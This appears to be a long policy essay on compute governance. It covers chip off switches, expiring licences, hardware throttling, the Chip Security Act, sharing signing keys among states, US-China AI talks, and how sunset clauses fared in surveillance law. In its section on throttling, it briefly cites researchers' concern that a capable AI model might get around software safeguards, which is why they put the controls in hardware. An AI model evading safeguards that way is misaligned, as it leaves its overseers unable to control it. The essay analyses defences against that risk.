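Suppose an American regulator discovers an undeclared 100-day training run on its 40th day. If a court takes two weeks to issue an order and inspectors then disconnect the cluster, the run ends on day 54, about half complete. An off switch would have ended it on day 40, which is better but rarely decisive. Cloud companies can act faster than a court by suspending a customer's account, and Ansari rates this as deployable today.

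An off switch is more useful when the operator or its government refuses inspections, because a reporting regime can then respond only with diplomacy, sanctions or force. The US Commerce Department already has broad authority to block chip exports without asking Congress, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, but a ban on new sales doesn't affect chips already delivered. A switch would also help if a trained model were attacking other computers and every hour mattered.

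In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) argue for a power to stop dangerous training, which they want to make "not only illegal but logistically and technically infeasible". They compare this to a government making employers withhold tax from wages instead of chasing people for back taxes later.

One of their tools is a cap that automatically halts a chip after a set number of operations. A cap on single chips could not enforce the 10²⁶ rule on its own. In a run on 29,000 chips, each chip does about 3.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, and a chip serving customers for the same 100 days could do just as much. The cap would need something like the guarantee processors' receipts to tell the two uses apart.

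### Licences that expire

In a licensing scheme, the regulator signs a permit for a specific chip that lasts for a set time or a set number of operations. The chip supplies a fresh random number for each permit, as in attestation, and checks the signature against a public key built into its circuits.

Ansari describes two versions of an off switch. One uses the tiny security blocks scattered across the chip, each of which shuts down a piece of circuitry the chip needs when the permit runs out. In the other, called offline licensing, an expired chip slows to 1% of its normal speed, so a 100-day run would take about 27 years. Intel already sells a product that unlocks processor features in a similar way, but Ansari rates off switches built into AI chips as "requires R&D".

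If a licensed chip stops receiving the regulator's signal, it shuts down or runs very slowly. An owner can't avoid this by cutting the cable or moving the chip abroad, but a broken server or a war could also stop every honest owner's chips. The length of the licence determines both how quickly the regulator can switch chips off and how long they can keep running during an outage. The table assumes that 29,000 H100s are in use and that each chip renews its licence halfway through the term.

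| Length of licence | Most computing the chips could do after renewals end | Longest outage that stops nobody |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 45 days |
| 30 days | 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 15 days |
| 1 day | 10²⁴ FLOP | 12 hours |
| 1 hour | 4 × 10²² FLOP | 30 minutes |

A 90-day licence would let a company nearly finish a 10²⁶ FLOP run after the regulator had refused to renew it. An hourly licence would stop almost anything, but every data centre would depend on a renewal service that could never fail for more than half an hour. For the 10²⁶ rule, a one-week licence seems short enough, because the chips could complete only 7% of a run before they stopped.

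### Limits on linking chips

A regulator could instead limit how many chips can work together. In a design called a fixed set, the chips themselves enforce groups like those in Scher and Thiergart's check for inference. Ansari reports a proposal from a Commerce Department request for comment to keep data transfer with chips outside the group below 1 gigabyte a second.

This limit doesn't depend on a regular signal, so the chips would keep working in their groups through any outage. The weak point is repair, because if a replacement chip needs approval before it can join a group, a long silence from the regulator would gradually shrink the groups.

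It isn't clear that a limit of 1 GB a second would prevent much. If the limit applied to a group of 128 chips, sending the 1,000 GB update for a trillion-parameter model would take 17 minutes. If it applied to each chip, the 128 chips could split the update and send it in 8 seconds. With training steps of ten seconds, the per-chip limit would less than double the training time.

Ansari found no published analysis of what limit would block frontier training while allowing other large-scale computing. He also cites Al Ramiah and colleagues' warning that better distributed training methods make such limits less useful in the long run. He considers limits built into the chips speculative, but limits imposed by outside equipment achievable in the near term.

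### Slowing AI work on command

*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) proposes slowing a chip rather than stopping it. Ma and Forzani worry that a capable AI model might get around software safeguards, so they would put the controls in circuits that software cannot reach.

The controls restrict the chip's memory. An AI chip constantly moves numbers between its processing cores and a cache, which is a small, fast store that all the cores share. The paper, published in July 2026, uses a detailed software simulation of Nvidia's A100 to test four ways of hindering this traffic. The table shows how much speed the chip loses at the strongest setting tested, which is an eighth of the normal resource or eight times the normal delay.

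| Control | Reading a prompt | Writing a reply |
|---|---|---|
| Shrink the shared cache | 80% | 3% |
| Delay the cache's answers | 3% | 80% |
| Limit how often the cache answers | 66% | 19% |
| Limit access to the cores' own memory | 63% | 17% |

A loss of 80% means the work takes five times as long. For the three controls that slow prompt reading, the speed settled at its new level within 5,000 to 80,000 clock cycles. At the A100's clock speed, 80,000 cycles last about 57 microseconds. The paper gives 50 milliseconds, which looks like a unit error. Each control would add at most about 10,000 one-bit memory cells to the chip, a negligible number.

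Ma and Forzani also simulated six programs unrelated to language models, including graphics and scientific computing, and found that the controls slowed all but one of them far less than the AI tasks. The exception was a physics simulation that relies heavily on the cores' own memory. Switching off some of the cores instead slowed nearly everything.

These results are promising, but nobody has built the controls into a real chip, and the simulations covered only inference. Training relies on large matrix multiplications much like those in prompt reading, so it would probably slow down too, but an operator could make up for a fivefold slowdown by using five times as many chips. Ma and Forzani also assume that even someone with physical access to the chip cannot alter its circuits, though a state with a good laboratory might be able to.

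The order to slow down could come from a detector on the chip or from a trusted outside authority. Ma and Forzani expect adversaries to try to block outside orders but don't specify what a chip should do if an order is blocked. A chip that slows only when ordered would keep running at full speed, whereas one that needs a current licence would stop once the licence lapsed. A designer could combine the two by making a chip drop to a fifth of its speed when its licence lapses. An outage would then hurt honest owners less than a complete stop would, and disconnecting a chip would no longer keep it running at full speed indefinitely.

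### Nvidia, the H20 and the case against a switch

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back-door risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to sell in China within American export limits. Nvidia said publicly in August that its chips have no back doors and should not have them. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes Nvidia's slogan, "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." Nvidia argued that built-in controls would give hackers a single point to attack and damage trust in American technology.

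Nvidia has a commercial interest in this position, but the H20 dispute supports part of it. A government intervened on suspicion alone that the chip had a hidden control, and a seller would struggle to prove that a chip with billions of transistors lacks one. A law requiring an off switch would confirm such suspicions.

The security argument against a switch is stronger. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* objects even to the bill's tracking requirements on security grounds, and a switch would be a much more valuable target. If one key works on every chip, an enemy who steals it could halt hundreds of thousands of chips in a night, including those that hospitals and banks rely on. A criminal could demand a ransom for not using it. If chips need hourly licences, an attacker could do the same damage without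 the key by knocking the licensing service offline for an afternoon.

Critics often cite the Clipper Chip, an American encryption device of the 1990s with a built-in way for the government to read messages. The government abandoned it after security experts and privacy advocates objected. The experts warned that other people might find a way to use access built for the authorities, and the same concern applies to a mechanism for switching chips off.

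Ansari thinks the main objection to remote disablement is political. Whoever can switch off another country's chips has leverage over its economy, and many governments will refuse to accept that.

Nvidia accepts some remote controls, saying that software features "controlled by the user" are not back doors. An owner might well want to disable a stolen chip. But a switch that the owner controls cannot stop the owner, which compute governance sometimes has to do.

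### What the Chip Security Act says about kill switches

Senator Tom Cotton's original bill, introduced in May 2025, had no clause against kill switches. It told the Commerce Department to study ways to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips, and to require any additional mechanisms it found appropriate. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy read these provisions as covering slowdowns and kill switches. By March 2026 the House version had a new clause. FDD Action, an advocacy group that supports the bill, wrote in its *Action Alert* (2026) that this clause ensures the required mechanisms do not affect how chips function.

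Huizenga's text of June 2026 keeps a clause under which nothing in the Act should be read as directing the department to require a mechanism that could hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would disable a chip outside a permitted area. His text also drops the study of ways to modify illegally acquired chips, and it allows, rather than obliges, the department to require stronger mechanisms later.

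The Act's clause on kill switches limits what the Act orders the department to do. It does not forbid the department to require a switch on its own initiative, so it is weaker than the ban that the Center for AI Safety Action Fund says it is. Another clause leaves the department's other export powers untouched. A future secretary could therefore try to make a switch a condition of an export licence, although a court might take the first clause as a sign that Congress did not want one. If Congress means to ban switches, it should write that the department "may not require" them under this or any other law.

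The final wording could still change. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, the version agreed in December 2026 would require location tracking or inventory monitoring. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that officials could find a diverted chip but not disable it, and that Representative Foster plans a stricter bill for next year that would require chips to verify licences.

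As it stands, the Act would create a reporting system. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund points out that a chip with ping software would keep working normally even if it were moved to another country. If a ping fails, an honest owner loses only the time it takes to explain the failure.

### Making a switch less dangerous

Designers could limit the commands that a chip accepts. If the only valid order is "run at one fifth of normal speed", a thief with the key can do much less harm than if the chip also accepted an order to stop completely, and Ma and Forzani's results suggest that most other programs would be little affected. But a hospital that uses AI to read scans would still find that the AI runs five times slower, and a foreign government would still object that someone else can slow its economy.

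A delay would give owners time to respond. If every shutdown order took effect after 72 hours, and the owner and a court were notified immediately, the court could cancel an order sent by mistake or with a stolen key, as long as cancelling required a different key. In 72 hours, 29,000 H100s would complete only 3% of a 10²⁶ FLOP run, so the delay would barely weaken a rule on training. It would be far too long if a model were attacking other computers. A delayed switch loses its speed advantage over a court order but still works where inspectors cannot go.

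Public logs would deter governments from secretly switching off one company's or critic's chips, because a chip would obey a shutdown order only if it came with proof that the order was in the log. A log does not stop a government that is willing to act openly, and it reveals theft of the key but doesn't prevent it. Logs also work poorly with licences, because a regulator that doesn't renew one has issued no order to record. The regulator would have to publish its refusals, and owners would need a right to report any that it left out.

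Limiting the off switch to frontier-scale clusters would spare most chip owners. This is hard to do inside the chip, since a university and a frontier laboratory may buy the same one, and attackers could still target a dormant switch. The network equipment between racks is a better place for it. Frontier training needs fast connections between racks but most inference does not, so a device that slowed those connections on command would interrupt training and leave most inference running. Operators could also install it without waiting for a new generation of chips.

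An off switch in the network would address much of the security objection, because a hijacker could delay training runs but not shut down the services people use. For the same reason, the switch could not stop a dangerous model that was already running. The political objection would remain, because foreign governments also have frontier clusters, and whether they accepted the switch would depend largely on who held the keys.

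## Sharing control among several states

An off switch with a single key gives the key's holder power over every chip the switch controls. Cryptography can divide that power so that a chip responds only when several key holders agree.

### How to split a key

The simplest method gives each holder a separate private key. The chip stores the matching public keys and accepts an order only if it carries enough valid signatures.

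Alternatively, engineers can divide one key into shares. Suppose the key is the number 7, and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. A dealer draws a line that starts at height 7 on a graph and rises by a randomly chosen amount, say 3, with each step to the right. The three holders receive the heights after one, two and three steps, which are 10, 13 and 16. Any two of them can draw the line through their points and follow it back to 7. One holder alone learns nothing about the key, because a line through a single point can start at any height. Real systems use far larger numbers, and they can require three holders by using a curve instead of a line.

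The dealer in this example knows the key, and so does anyone who later puts the shares together. In newer methods, the holders generate their shares jointly and each uses its share to produce part of a signature, so the whole key never exists in one place. But the result looks like an ordinary signature and often doesn't show who took part. Separate keys are probably better for a treaty because they leave a record of which governments approved an order.

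### All three signatures or any two

Suppose chips need a new licence every week and three states each hold a key. Each state signs in 99% of weeks, and their failures are unrelated. If all three must sign, the licence arrives in 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 = 97.0% of weeks, and the chips sit idle for about a week and a half each year. If two signatures are enough, the licence arrives in 99.97% of weeks and fails to arrive about once in 64 years.

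| Signatures needed | Weeks in which chips run | Who can stop the chips by refusing | Who must collude to license a forbidden run |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 97.0% | Any one state | All three |
| Any two | 99.97% | Any two | Any two |
| Any one | 99.9999% | Only all three together | Nobody, since one state can do it alone |

The order is reversed for theft. If each key has a 1% chance of being stolen in a given year, the chance that a thief gets enough keys to issue licences is one in a million under the first rule, about 3 in 10,000 under the second and 3% under the third.

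Each rule can also be abused in a different way. If all three states must sign, one can withhold its signature until the others give it something it wants. If only two must sign, one state can no longer do this, but two can license their own forbidden runs over the third's objections, or refuse it licences until it accepts their terms.

All of this applies to licences, where chips stop unless their licence is renewed. If chips instead run by default and stop only on an order, requiring three signatures on that order makes them very hard to stop, and requiring one makes it easy. "Joint control" is therefore too vague for a treaty. The drafters might let two of the three states renew licences but require all three to tighten the rules.

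The 99.97% figure also depends on failures being unrelated, and a war could stop several signers from responding at once. Votes may not be independent either. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that nine countries, including Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom, joined the United States in a November 2026 declaration on protecting AI supply chains. If one of them held the third key, China might expect it to vote with Washington, and under a two-signature rule those two countries could decide every vote.

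### Four ways to share the power

Under Plan A, from the AI Futures Project, the United States and China can each halt the other's chips, while each regulates its own companies. In a January 2025 essay, *d/acc: one year later*, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin suggested requiring three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties, to sign a permit every week. The permit would cover all industrial AI chips or none.

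The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at MIRI puts an Executive Council in charge, with the United States and China as its first members. Petrie and colleagues leave open who would set the rules for their flexHEGs, which could be anyone from the chip's owner to a "quorum of states".

| Proposal | Members | How they decide | What they see | What a state faces if it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
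| Plan A | The United States and China, with other countries joining | Either can halt the other's chips | Workloads in monitored data centres | Possible loss of data centres within its rival's reach |
| Buterin's permits | Three international bodies | All must sign each week | Nothing about any particular chip | Its covered chips still need the permit |
| MIRI's draft | Two states on the council, many in the wider coalition | The council governs, and a technical body coordinates the checks | Where chips are and how owners use them, plus interviews and intelligence | The pressure the coalition puts on outsiders, including sanctions |
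| Joint flexHEG rules | Whichever states the parties choose | An agreed number approve each change | Whatever the approved rules allow the devices to report | Chips that may stop without the group's updates |

Buterin's permit would specify the week but not the chip, so a single message would work for every covered chip in the world. Nobody could license a friendly country's data centres and withhold permission from the rest, and the signers would need no register or information about workloads. To prevent owners from reusing old messages, each chip would have to count its own running time and accept each message only once.

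The drawback is that the bodies could not punish a single offender. If one company broke the 10²⁶ rule, they could stop it only by also stopping every other business that depends on the covered chips. Buterin intended a rarer use, an emergency pause that would cut the world's available computing by 90% or more for a year or two. Even then, a global stop would harm the United States, which has most of the world's AI supercomputing capacity, far more than a country with almost none. A government with few chips and influence over one of the signing bodies would therefore have a powerful threat that it could carry out with little harm to itself.

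Scher and colleagues kept their council small because rules are easier to change when fewer parties have to agree, but they want the rules to bind everyone. They estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. The draft starts with two governments making decisions for the world, though other powerful states might join the council later.

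Besides requiring joint approval of updates, flexHEGs could require several states to consent before any large training run begins. Each state with a blocking vote could then veto the others' research. Petrie and colleagues want the deadline for installing updates to be adjustable, so three months could later become one week. Whoever can shorten the deadline can increase their own control over the chips, so a treaty should set a minimum.

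Somebody also has to receive declarations, schedule inspections and follow up on alarms. Daley's hypothetical agreement between the United States and China gives these tasks to a secretariat that the two governments run jointly. Because officials from both sides would work in the office, neither government could quietly drop an inquiry into its own companies. But both governments would also see everything the office received, so the secretariat should receive as little raw data as possible. It does not need to hold a key, and keeping the keys elsewhere would prevent the people who collect the evidence from also imposing the penalty.

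### Would sharing spread power?

Splitting a key between the United States and China limits what each can do to the other, but to Brazil or Kenya the two may look like one authority. Scher and colleagues expect the coalition to offer reluctant states benefits such as security and access to AI infrastructure, and to apply sanctions if that fails. They also provide for disrupting dangerous AI projects that persist. A country outside the council would have no vote on the limits on its research, and it would have no comparable way to restrain the two states that set them.

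More signers would help. If five states held keys and four had to sign, neither great power could block a licence alone, and the two together could not approve one. If each signer were available in 99% of weeks, the chips would run in 99.9% of them. But the great powers have little reason to accept this. The five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council have kept their vetoes since 1945, and a government that expects AI to decide its military standing would probably demand a veto too.

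Some smaller states have bargaining power. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, a critique of Plan A, Dave Friedman points out that Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands have interests and leverage of their own. The Netherlands, for example, has ASML. Such countries could demand a key in return for making the locks work. That would widen control beyond two governments, but only to countries that already matter to the chip supply.

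States can also use vetoes for purposes unrelated to safety. The United States and China already use supplies as leverage. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that days before the presidents met in November 2026, the United States tightened its limits on China's access to AI chips, and China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. China's suspension of a ban on exporting gallium and other critical minerals to the United States was due to expire the same month. If a rival's data centres needed a weekly signature to keep running, the power to withhold it would give a state more leverage, and withholding it would take effect faster than a mineral ban.

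Designers can weaken this threat by making devices stop only new frontier-scale training when a signature is missing, as a switch in the network would. Petrie and colleagues list "irrevocably allowed workloads" among the rules that devices might carry from the start. Such a list could keep ordinary inference running even after a unanimous vote to stop it, but it would also protect a dangerous model already in use.

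A treaty that treats governments fairly might still not protect the people they govern. Under Plan A, each state regulates its own companies. If the US government used the monitoring to read Americans' conversations, or the Chinese government used it to close a critic's business, the other government would lose nothing and have little reason to protest. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would create some authoritarian risk, though they think it would create less than the present course does.

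Friedman similarly objects to Plan A's claim that China is not an actor "in whom power would concentrate by default". He thinks this makes sense only if power means global leadership in AI. Within China, AI could still concentrate power further in the Communist Party and the state.

One remedy would be to require a foreign government's signature for domestic shutdowns, so that Beijing, for example, could not switch off a Chinese company on its own. Few governments would tolerate this, and the foreign signer might care more about weakening the company than protecting it. Requiring a domestic court's signature is more realistic, but it would restrain a government only if the courts are independent and the government obeys them.

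Sharing keys among several states reduces the danger that a single state will command everyone's chips, which matters if, as Kokotajlo argues, several governments are less bad than one dictator. But when two governments hold keys and both want more control at home, sharing the keys does not protect their citizens.

### Why would a state stay?

Friedman mainly objects that Plan A mistakes a shared interest for a bargain that both sides would keep. The United States and China may both fear losing control of AI and still disagree about who should lead, who gets access to frontier research and who may inspect sites linked to the military. Verification can show that a state has broken a rule, but it cannot give that state a reason to keep accepting the rule as technology, leaders and relative power change.

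Suppose the United States and China each care only about their own share of the benefits from advanced AI, and the winner of a race would take everything. Both think the race has a 10% chance of ending in a catastrophe that leaves nothing for anyone, and that the United States would have an 80% chance of winning if it ended safely. Racing then gives the United States an expected 72% of the benefits and China 18%. Both would prefer an agreement that gave the United States, say, 77% and China 23%.

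Now suppose China thinks it would win 40% of the safe races, while the United States still puts its own chances at 80%. By their own estimates, racing is worth 36% of the benefits to China and 72% to the United States. Together they want 108%, so no division can satisfy both, however good the inspections are.

The same thing can happen years after the signing. If China accepted 23% and then caught up until everyone agreed that it would win 40% of safe races, it would do better by leaving, and even perfect verification would only let the United States detect its exit.

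Friedman thinks Plan A would struggle to satisfy both the United States and China. It offers China access to algorithms and time to catch up, which Washington is likely to refuse. But an agreement that kept a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment enforced by technology. He also doubts that the plan's checks remove the need for trust, since each side must still rely on the initial declarations of computing power, the monitoring hardware, the inspectors and whoever settles disputes.

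He also worries about the plan's deterrents against leaving. The plan would put Chinese data centres in Canada and American ones in Mongolia, where the other side could destroy them if the agreement broke down. The plan's term for this is "mutually assured compute destruction". Nuclear deterrence is relatively stable because some weapons would survive a first strike, but these data centres might not. In a crisis or false alarm, a government might strike or seize them before its rival could.

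The team behind Plan A concedes much of this in its own documents. Friedman reports that its members individually give the plan a 3 to 15% chance of happening and estimate a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years, or roughly 6% a year. The AI Futures Project's announcement presents the plan as a recommendation rather than a prediction, and calls it "plausible enough to aim for".

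The plan argues that governments' incentives will change once they understand the danger. According to Friedman, its list of questions and answers suggests that the Chinese Communist Party does not yet grasp the importance of highly capable AI but will change its position when the stakes become evident. This would make a large difference in the calculation above. If both countries put the chance of catastrophe at 30%, the United States would want only 56% of the benefits and China 28%, even if they still disagreed about who would win, which leaves 16% to bargain over.

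Friedman replies that Chinese leaders might understand the risks and still prefer a weaker AI industry that they control. He is right that fear alone may not be enough, because the calculation omits how much a government values its independence. But he offers no evidence that Chinese leaders think this way, and the authors offer little evidence against it.

A reader of the announcement defended the plan on different grounds, arguing that because the authors expect the agreement to collapse eventually, they want it to slow AI only enough for safety research to get ahead. On that view, an agreement that lasted eight years could still be worth having. This defense depends on the safety research succeeding in time. Otherwise, the race resumes with more capable systems and, given Plan A's terms, a smaller gap between the rivals.

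Another commenter pointed out that someone might discover a way to build extremely capable AI with very little computing, and that more openness between governments could make this problem worse. If officials from each country worked inside the other's AI laboratories and the discovery happened there, both governments would know the method, and each could use it in secret on too few chips for the other to find. The agreement would then depend on each government fearing the technology too much to use it.

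Petrie and colleagues suggest that a leading developer could run its model on flexHEG devices in a rival country. The rival would get private access that nobody could revoke, and the developer would know that the rival could not copy the model or remove its safeguards. China could then share in the benefits without receiving the algorithms that the United States would refuse to hand over. But the devices do not exist yet, and a country that used them would depend on its rival for every improvement.

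Friedman himself would begin with much less. He suggests narrow obligations, limited inspections, concessions that each side can reverse, outside arbitration and fixed notice periods for withdrawal, all backed by domestic laws that can survive a change of leadership. He would treat Plan A as a distant possibility. He doesn't discuss the risk of starting slowly. If the danger arrives before the limited agreements become stronger, they will not be able to stop it.

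### Where talks between Washington and Beijing stand

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI risks, but not about joint control of chips. On 20 September 2026, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed a system of alerts about AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the discussion did not cover chip export controls.

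Later that month the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which differ mainly in the dialogue's name. The White House calls it a dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, and the Chinese government calls it an AI dialogue.

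By mid-November the channel was not yet working, and the two sides still relied mostly on direct contact between senior officials, according to VOA. Part of the difficulty is domestic, because a government cannot warn others about an incident it doesn't know about. Lizzi Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, point out that no American federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. China has more regulation but divides oversight among several bodies.

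President Trump and President Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account promised more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough. Bessent said the next day that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. As of 28 November, neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

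The topics the US and Chinese governments have announced do not include verification. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that before the summit, Bessent listed incident alerts, methods for testing advanced models before release, and human judgement. Chinese and Western scholars have already studied verification together. Shih, Song and colleagues' *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026), published on 24 November, uses past cooperation between the countries to examine how far they could verify each other's commitments on AI.

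Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that US-China relations now allow. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes his view that China is behind in AI but close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes any cooperation harder. He still sees the dialogue as a way to build confidence. Friedman also recommends alerts and crisis hotlines, among other small steps.

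China is becoming less dependent on the chips that an American lock could control. Bessent said after the Shenzhen meeting that Chinese companies were ordering few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chips they can buy under licence, because China was trying to build its own supply. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he thought China was probably many years behind. Shared keys would bind both countries only if Chinese factories built the same locks into their own chips.

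## Setting end dates and conditions for expansion

Sharing keys settles who can use a power over chips, but someone also has to decide how long the power lasts and who may expand it. A common proposal is to start with a chip register and location checks, and to strengthen the regime only if AI proves dangerous. Supporters say this costs little now and saves years if a government later has to act. Critics see it as the first step towards a regime that nobody would have accepted all at once. Both views have support because officials who can upgrade a tracking system quickly in an emergency can also do so when there isn't one.

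The usual safeguard is a sunset clause, a provision that ends a power on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Knowing how one measure leads to another helps in judging how well such a clause would work.

### How a first step makes the next one easier

In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), the American law professor Eugene Volokh examined how one decision can make another more likely, even when many supporters of the first oppose the second. *Slippery Slope June*, a post on his blog, The Volokh Conspiracy, uses the claim that gun registration might lead to confiscation as an example.

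The simplest way one measure leads to another is by making the next one cheaper. Once police have a list of gun owners, for example, confiscating guns costs less. Similarly, a chip-tracking law would fund signing keys, landmark servers and an office of inspectors. Adding reports on workloads might then take only a software update and a new regulation. Legislators who had opposed workload reports because of the expense would lose that objection, though privacy objections would remain.

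A first rule can also create demand for stricter enforcement. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Enforcement Need Slippery Slopes* (2022) uses a marijuana ban as an example. Some people would rather keep the drug legal, but once a ban exists, they prefer harsh enforcement to a law that everyone ignores. The table applies this to 100 imaginary legislators choosing among no chip controls, location checks, and licences that a chip needs to run.

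| Legislators | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | No controls | Licences | Location checks |
| 30 | Location checks | No controls | Licences |
| 40 | Licences | Location checks | No controls |

Location checks beat no controls by 70 votes to 30. A year later, licences beat location checks by 70 to 30, because the 30 who voted for no controls think a tracking law that smugglers can ignore is the worst outcome. Licences would have lost a direct vote against no controls by 60 to 40. The 30 who voted for location checks both times end up with the result they like least, and would have done better to vote against location checks at the start.

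Fear of the second step can therefore defeat a first step that most people want. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Reacting to the Possibility of Slippage* calls this an inefficiency and suggests that combining proposals can sometimes avoid it. For chips, Congress could pass location checks together with a hard-to-repeal ban on operating licences. Supporters of tracking would then have their own reason to back the limits critics want.

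Laws can change attitudes too. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes* argues that people who see a rule in force may conclude that the reasons behind it are sound, and then accept other proposals based on the same reasons. This depends on what people perceive the reasons to be, so the statute should state its purpose narrowly. If Congress justifies tracking as a way to stop smuggling to China, that reason doesn't support monitoring a laboratory in Texas, whereas the claim that governments should know where all powerful computing is would support much wider monitoring.

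Finally, a decision can change who has political power. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Types of Political Power Slippery Slopes* lists changes to voting rules, such as supermajority requirements, as one example. A tracking law could have a similar effect by giving companies that sell audits or run landmark servers a reason to lobby for more checks. A chipmaker that had already paid for compliance might also want its competitors to bear the same cost.

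### The second step in the Chip Security Act

The original Chip Security Act of May 2025 would have allowed the government to expand its requirements for chips. According to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*, a summary of the bill as introduced, the Commerce Department would have had one year to study further mechanisms, including protection against tampering and verification of workloads. If it found any appropriate, it could have required them in exported chips within two years of the study, without another vote in Congress. The law's scope could thus have expanded within three years from the location of chips to what they compute.

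Later versions have so far narrowed this path to expansion. The marked-up House draft of July 2025 appears to remove workload verification from the list of subjects to study, although it keeps "any other method" that the secretary considers appropriate for preventing unauthorized use. In June 2026, Huizenga's text made stronger mechanisms optional for the department. But the July draft sets no end date for location checks, even though the department's duty to assess new mechanisms and report to Congress ends after a few years.

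Pressure for a second step now comes from outside the Act, from Representative Foster, who plans to propose operating licences next year. According to Infobae, Foster believes political support for location checks has grown since the scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore customer of Nvidia that American authorities are investigating for alleged chip smuggling. Under the Act, officials who found a smuggled chip could not disable it, and this kind of gap creates demand for stronger enforcement.

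This doesn't prove that tracking leads to licences. Foster announced his plan before Congress had passed the Act, so he may have preferred licences all along, like the 40 legislators in the example. The test will be whether members who wanted only tracking come to support licences once tracking is in force.

### When voluntary testing became a licence

Expansion can also happen without any new law. In *What Should Be Done* (Hyperdimensional, June 2026), former White House staff member Dean Ball describes an executive order that set up a voluntary programme to test frontier models. When President Trump signed it, Ball argued that it would work as compulsory licensing. Within weeks, by his account, the administration had revoked public access to Anthropic's model Fable over security fears, and OpenAI was limiting GPT-5.6 to a small group of American companies at the government's request.

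Ball's main complaint is that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval. He also points out that developers recover much of a model's cost in the few months after release, so an undefined delay is expensive. He states at the start of his essay that it does not give OpenAI's view, but OpenAI was one of the companies affected.

His account is a good example of a voluntary arrangement becoming binding, but weaker evidence that one step caused the next. Ball considers the security concerns serious and attributes the government's actions to AI progress. Only seven months earlier, a leaked draft order had called catastrophic risk from AI a "purely speculative suspicion". The government might have restricted the models even without the testing programme.

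The case also shows that sunset clauses, which can end a statutory power, do little against requests that companies feel unable to refuse. A compute law should therefore forbid officials from withholding access to chips, or permission to release a model, from companies that refuse "voluntary" measures the law does not list.

### A surveillance power that ended

American surveillance law offers a longer record. Congress passed section 215 of the Patriot Act soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Liu (2021) explains in *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions* that investigators could previously obtain four kinds of business records in foreign intelligence cases, such as those of hotels and car-hire firms. Section 215 extended this to "any tangible thing" and lowered the standard of evidence.

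The power was due to expire at the end of 2005. Congress extended it at least six times, once for only about five weeks, until it reached a new end date of 1 June 2015. Congress passed all of these extensions before the press revealed, in the summer of 2013, that the National Security Agency had been using section 215 to collect telephone records in bulk. A sunset clause gives voters little protection if the government can hide what it does with the power.

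The repeated deadlines did bring some changes. The 2005 renewal law required investigators to give facts showing that the records were relevant, and required a senior FBI official to approve requests for library, medical and certain other sensitive records. After the revelations, the power lapsed for a day in June 2015 before Congress revived it with new limits. It lapsed again on 15 March 2020, when lawmakers failed to agree on wider reforms, according to EFF, a digital rights group. Congress had still not renewed it when Liu wrote a year later.

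Even then, the power did not end completely, because an exception allowed its use for investigations that had begun, or possible offences that had taken place, before the expiry date. The Justice Department reported that it had asked for orders under this exception and that the surveillance court had granted them in a limited number of cases. It added that the FBI might get some of the same information with other tools, including grand jury subpoenas.

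Section 215 is evidence for both sides of the dispute. The government turned a power to request relevant records into bulk collection, which is a clear case of function creep. But the power expired after more than 18 years because keeping it required Congress to renew it, and Congress did not.

### A law that expired while collection continued

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets American agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a court order for each target. Messages that Americans exchange with those targets enter the same databases, and the FBI can search for them without a warrant. In 2008, Congress gave the section an automatic repeal date, and it has set a new one with each renewal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act*.

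The April 2024 renewal extended FISA Section 702 for two years and wrote the FBI's approval procedures for searches of Americans' data into law. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that the FBI's count of such searches fell 94%, from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025. The count had already fallen to 5,518 in 2024, before rising in 2025.

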